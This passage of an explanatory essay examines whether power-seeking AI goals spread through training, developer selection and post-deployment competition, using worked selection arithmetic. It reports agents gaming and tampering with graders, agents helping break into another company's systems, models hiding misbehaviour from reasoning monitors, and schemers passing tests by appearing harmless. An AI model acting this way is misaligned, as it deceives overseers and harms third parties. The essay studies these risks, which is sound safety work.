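The two versions that permit the shortcut are the most relevant to instrumental convergence. They differ only in whether the shortcut helps, and models took it far more often when it helped. This suggests that the models took the shortcut partly because it was useful. Raising the stakes made no difference, perhaps because the official procedure still worked.

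The overall rate of 5.1% is an average that gives the eight versions equal weight. For any mix of tasks,

overall rate = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *w*<sub>1</sub> is the share of tasks of the first kind and *r*<sub>1</sub> is the rate on them. If 90% of tasks were like the first row of the table and 10% like the last, the same ten models would have a rate of 3.5%. The choice of subject matters as well. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so the rate was about 10% on those three and 1.4% on the other four.

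The designers of a test choose how much weight each kind of situation gets. *SysAdmin* and *Instrumental Choices* mostly use situations where extra power or a shortcut would be useful. That is sensible if the aim is to see what models do with the opportunity, but the results can't show how often ordinary work offers one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that it could be misleading to treat their results as estimates of risk in real use.

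### What people ask agents to do

Data on real use could supply the missing weights. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. A Claude model that classified the actions estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping.

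This work looks much more like fetching milk than curing cancer, but the customers' agents also did some open-ended work, such as trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. Most requests were for concrete jobs such as finding bugs, checking changes or drafting documents. But in the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

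If people keep assigning longer tasks, power-seeking rates measured on short ones may become less relevant. In *SysAdmin*, models showed power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This difference doesn't prove that long tasks cause power-seeking, since a model that does things nobody asked for will also take more steps. Azarm and colleagues found the link in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not in several other models.

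Even with usage data, we have to choose a measure, because we have to decide what to count. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that developers had published for agents. Tools for finance and business management made up 18% of the total but only 5% of downloads. Anthropic counted individual actions, which gives more weight to jobs with many steps.

Counting tasks and weighting them by working time can lead to opposite claims about most tasks. Suppose a company gives its agents 95 errands that take an hour each and five businesses to run for 2,000 hours each. The open-ended assignments are 5% of the total but take up 99% of the agents' working time.

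## Which goals gain influence

Counting by working time gives an hour of fixing bugs the same weight as an hour of running a bank. To know which goals will shape events, it makes more sense to weight each agent by its *influence*, roughly the resources it controls. A goal that few agents have can then carry a lot of weight. Suppose 1% of agents seek influence, and each holds 50 times the resources of an ordinary agent. In a group of 100, the influence-seeker has 50 units and the other 99 agents have one unit each, so its share is 50/149, or about 34%.

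The weighting can also reduce the share held by influence-seekers. If people give their most important jobs only to agents they have tested thoroughly, influence-seekers may have fewer resources than the average agent. If they make up 1% of agents and each has half the resources of an ordinary agent, together they hold about 0.5% of the total.

Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence tend to succeed, so once they appear in a large system they can come to dominate it, unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. His examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. This can happen even if most goals don't favour influence, given enough time and a few agents whose goals do.

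Suppose the 1% start with the same resources as everyone else, but their holdings grow 10% faster per period. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is a group's starting share and *g* is its growth factor relative to the rest, its share after *t* periods is

*s*(*t*) = *s*<sub>0</sub>*g*<sup>*t*</sup> / (*s*<sub>0</sub>*g*<sup>*t*</sup> + 1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>)

With *s*<sub>0</sub> = 0.01 and *g* = 1.1:

| Periods | Share held by influence-seekers |
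|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting share in place of a goal's prior weight and growth in place of its fit. If the group starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, it still passes one half, but takes 97 periods to do so. The initial share of influence-seekers therefore matters much less if their advantage lasts long enough. It is harder to establish whether they have such an advantage at all. It could come from training, the choices of developers and customers, or competition after deployment.

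### The conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Hendrycks takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

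- *Variation*: individuals differ from one another.
- *Retention*: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some kinds spread faster than others.

None of these three conditions requires genes. Web browsers meet all three, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome. AI systems meet them too, because companies adapt models for different purposes, build new models from old ones and copy whatever sells.

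But light bulbs also meet the conditions for natural selection. The conditions imply that some traits will spread but don't determine which, so Hendrycks needs a further reason to expect selfish ones. His main reason is that agents with weaker rules have more options. If one company tells its agent not to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can, and will do better whenever breaking the law would help. Tarsney's argument also relies on one agent's options including all of another's, and both arguments have the same weakness, which is that an agent's rules affect how other people treat it. A firm might let an accounting agent handle its money only if the agent can't steal, and the stricter agent then has options that the looser one lacks.

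In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find Hendrycks's argument unconvincing as it stands and point out that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which should make them submissive or sycophantic, whereas wild organisms evolved a drive for dominance because they competed for resources.

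The outcome seems to depend on who does the selecting. Centuries of breeding, for example, have made dogs friendlier than wolves. But Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to gain influence at first mostly by being useful and looking harmless, so selecting for usefulness wouldn't remove them.

### Selection during training

Influence has a different meaning within a single network. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define the influence of a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI system, as how much the system's actions depend on it. Patterns gain influence if they cause behaviour that gets them reinforced. For example, if picking up trash earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to that action.

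Christiano makes a version of the counting argument for schemers, since many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, and to do well in training as a way to get it. But training modifies systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers but finds it very plausible that they would appear by default.

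Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, deployment or something else closely tied to being selected.
- *Schemers*, as in Carlsmith's argument, want something else that being selected helps them get.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one kind of task and pleasing a grader in another.

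Only the schemers can be expected to seek long-term power whatever their particular goals are. A kludge might behave after deployment much as it did in training, so a high reward isn't enough to show that a system seeks power. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to find the best-rewarded motives reliably. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without discovering cheats that would have been rewarded, and their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motives.

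Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how training can spread traits that nobody rewards. They derive the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe evolution, for reinforcement learning. For a trait that we can score from a model's outputs, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is how much of the trait an output has, *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. Say 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95, the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. The covariance is 0.04, which equals the increase. Flattery can spread this way even if the developers rewarded only accuracy, as long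 as the flattering answers were more often accurate.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions after seeing a user's suggestion and was rewarded only for correct answers. The equation closely accounted for changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. In a simpler simulation, an unrewarded trait rose when it was correlated with good answers and fell when the correlation was negative, and a trait that appeared in none of the answers couldn't spread. So power-seeking could spread in training without anyone rewarding it, but only if it is correlated with something that is rewarded.

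*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

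A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a different local habit earns reward in each environment, and one general strategy earns reward in all of them. The general strategy starts a thousandth as strong as each local habit. Each training step strengthens the general strategy and the current environment's habit by 10%.

- After 100 steps in one environment, both have grown equally, so the general strategy is still a thousandth as strong as the habit.
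- After ten steps in each of ten environments, each habit has grown ten times and the general strategy 100 times. The general strategy is now about five times as strong as any one habit.

The general strategy doesn't have to be dangerous. Following the developers' instructions also works in every environment if the reward is accurate. Varied environments favour reward-seeking over honest work only where the two lead to different behaviour and reward-seeking gets more reward.

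The experimental results are mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more as training went on, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Developers can also select for good traits. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and *corrigibility* (accepting correction) in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains held up against attempts to undo them. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently push models towards particular goals, although a scheming model might pass the same tests.

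### What developers and customers choose

Developers test a model before releasing it, and may retrain or abandon it if they dislike what they find. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts the offer, which reveals its motivation. A schemer, or a system whose goal is to be deployed, declines because accepting might prevent its release.

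Here is how such testing could change the mix, with invented numbers:

| Kind of model | Before testing | Share rejected | After testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 900 | 5% | 855 |
| Reward-seekers | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| Schemers | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The testing cuts unwanted models from 10% of the total to about 2%, so it is well worth doing. But schemers' share of all models barely changes, so they go from a tenth of the unwanted models to nearly half. Christiano argues more generally that if you give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to seek influence.

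A 2023 *Marginal Revolution* post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, criticized Hendrycks for drawing extreme conclusions without a formal model. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, supplies such a model for AI systems that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each line of successors gets. In this model, a system's "fitness" is whatever people choose to reward. If a system can gain resources by deceiving its evaluators, in addition to those it gains by being capable, selection increases both capability and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment.

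That would help against flattery, but systems can attack an automatic test as well. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

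Customers also select among agents. A company that finds its agent spending another team's budget can switch to a different agent, and a supplier whose agents often overstep will lose business. If developers and customers reject power-seeking systems, we would expect low rates of power-seeking like those in *SysAdmin*, although those rates don't show that rejection is the cause. But customers can reject only what they notice, and as Hendrycks points out, a product can spread by being useful or merely by appearing useful.

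### Competition after deployment

Agents can compete directly only if they keep what they gain and pass on their traits to copies or successors. They might then spread for reasons that no developer or customer chose. Lo and Zhao model this with an aligned system, which uses some of its resources to help people, and a self-directed system, which uses all of its resources to replicate itself.

In the model, an aligned system gains its advantage when systems fail, because people may choose to restore the ones that helped them. Systems that share the same software and hardware can all fail together. Making people better off gives an aligned system no advantage by itself, because its competitors also benefit from a thriving human population.

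Suppose an aligned system multiplies by 1.6 in a normal year and a self-directed one by 2, and every fifth year a failure destroys most copies of both. Starting from one unit of each, these are their sizes after five years:

| What survives the failure | Aligned | Self-directed |
|---|---|---|
| People restore mostly aligned systems, so 50% of them survive and 10% of the others | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| People can't tell them apart, so 30% of each survive | 2.0 | 4.8 |
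| As in the first row, but self-directed systems can restore themselves, so 50% of each survive | 3.3 | 8.0 |

This is a simplified version of Lo and Zhao's model with invented numbers, but it has the same two weak points. Selection favours no alignment at all if accuracy in telling systems apart falls below a certain level, or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves. People may also stop making the effort, since someone who carefully rewards aligned systems bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Some alignment may remain but still be too little for people to survive.

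A goal could also spread between copies of the same model without any copy outcompeting another, so it might need to arise only once. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that if one deployed copy starts to pursue an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance, it might pass the goal on through shared memory or further training.

The evidence for this third kind of selection is the weakest. Lo and Zhao note that models already spread through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power and money, so the basic conditions are in place. But that doesn't show that influence-seeking agents grow faster than others. For now, people own the accounts and computers that agents use, and the law generally doesn't let an AI system own property. The money an agent earns usually goes to its owner, who can switch the agent off.

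Intervention of this kind can work without catching every influence-seeker. In the earlier example, the influence-seekers' share grows only because their holdings multiply by 1.1 each period relative to everyone else's. If people find and shut down 10% of them each period, the factor becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and their share slowly shrinks. Their share stays constant if people catch one in eleven each period. If people catch only 5%, the factor is 1.045, and the share passes one half after 105 periods.

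The rate may not stay constant, though. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, and argues that they work only while whoever does the suppressing understands more than the influence-seekers do. If people can no longer keep up and hand that work to AI systems, those systems are subject to the same selection.
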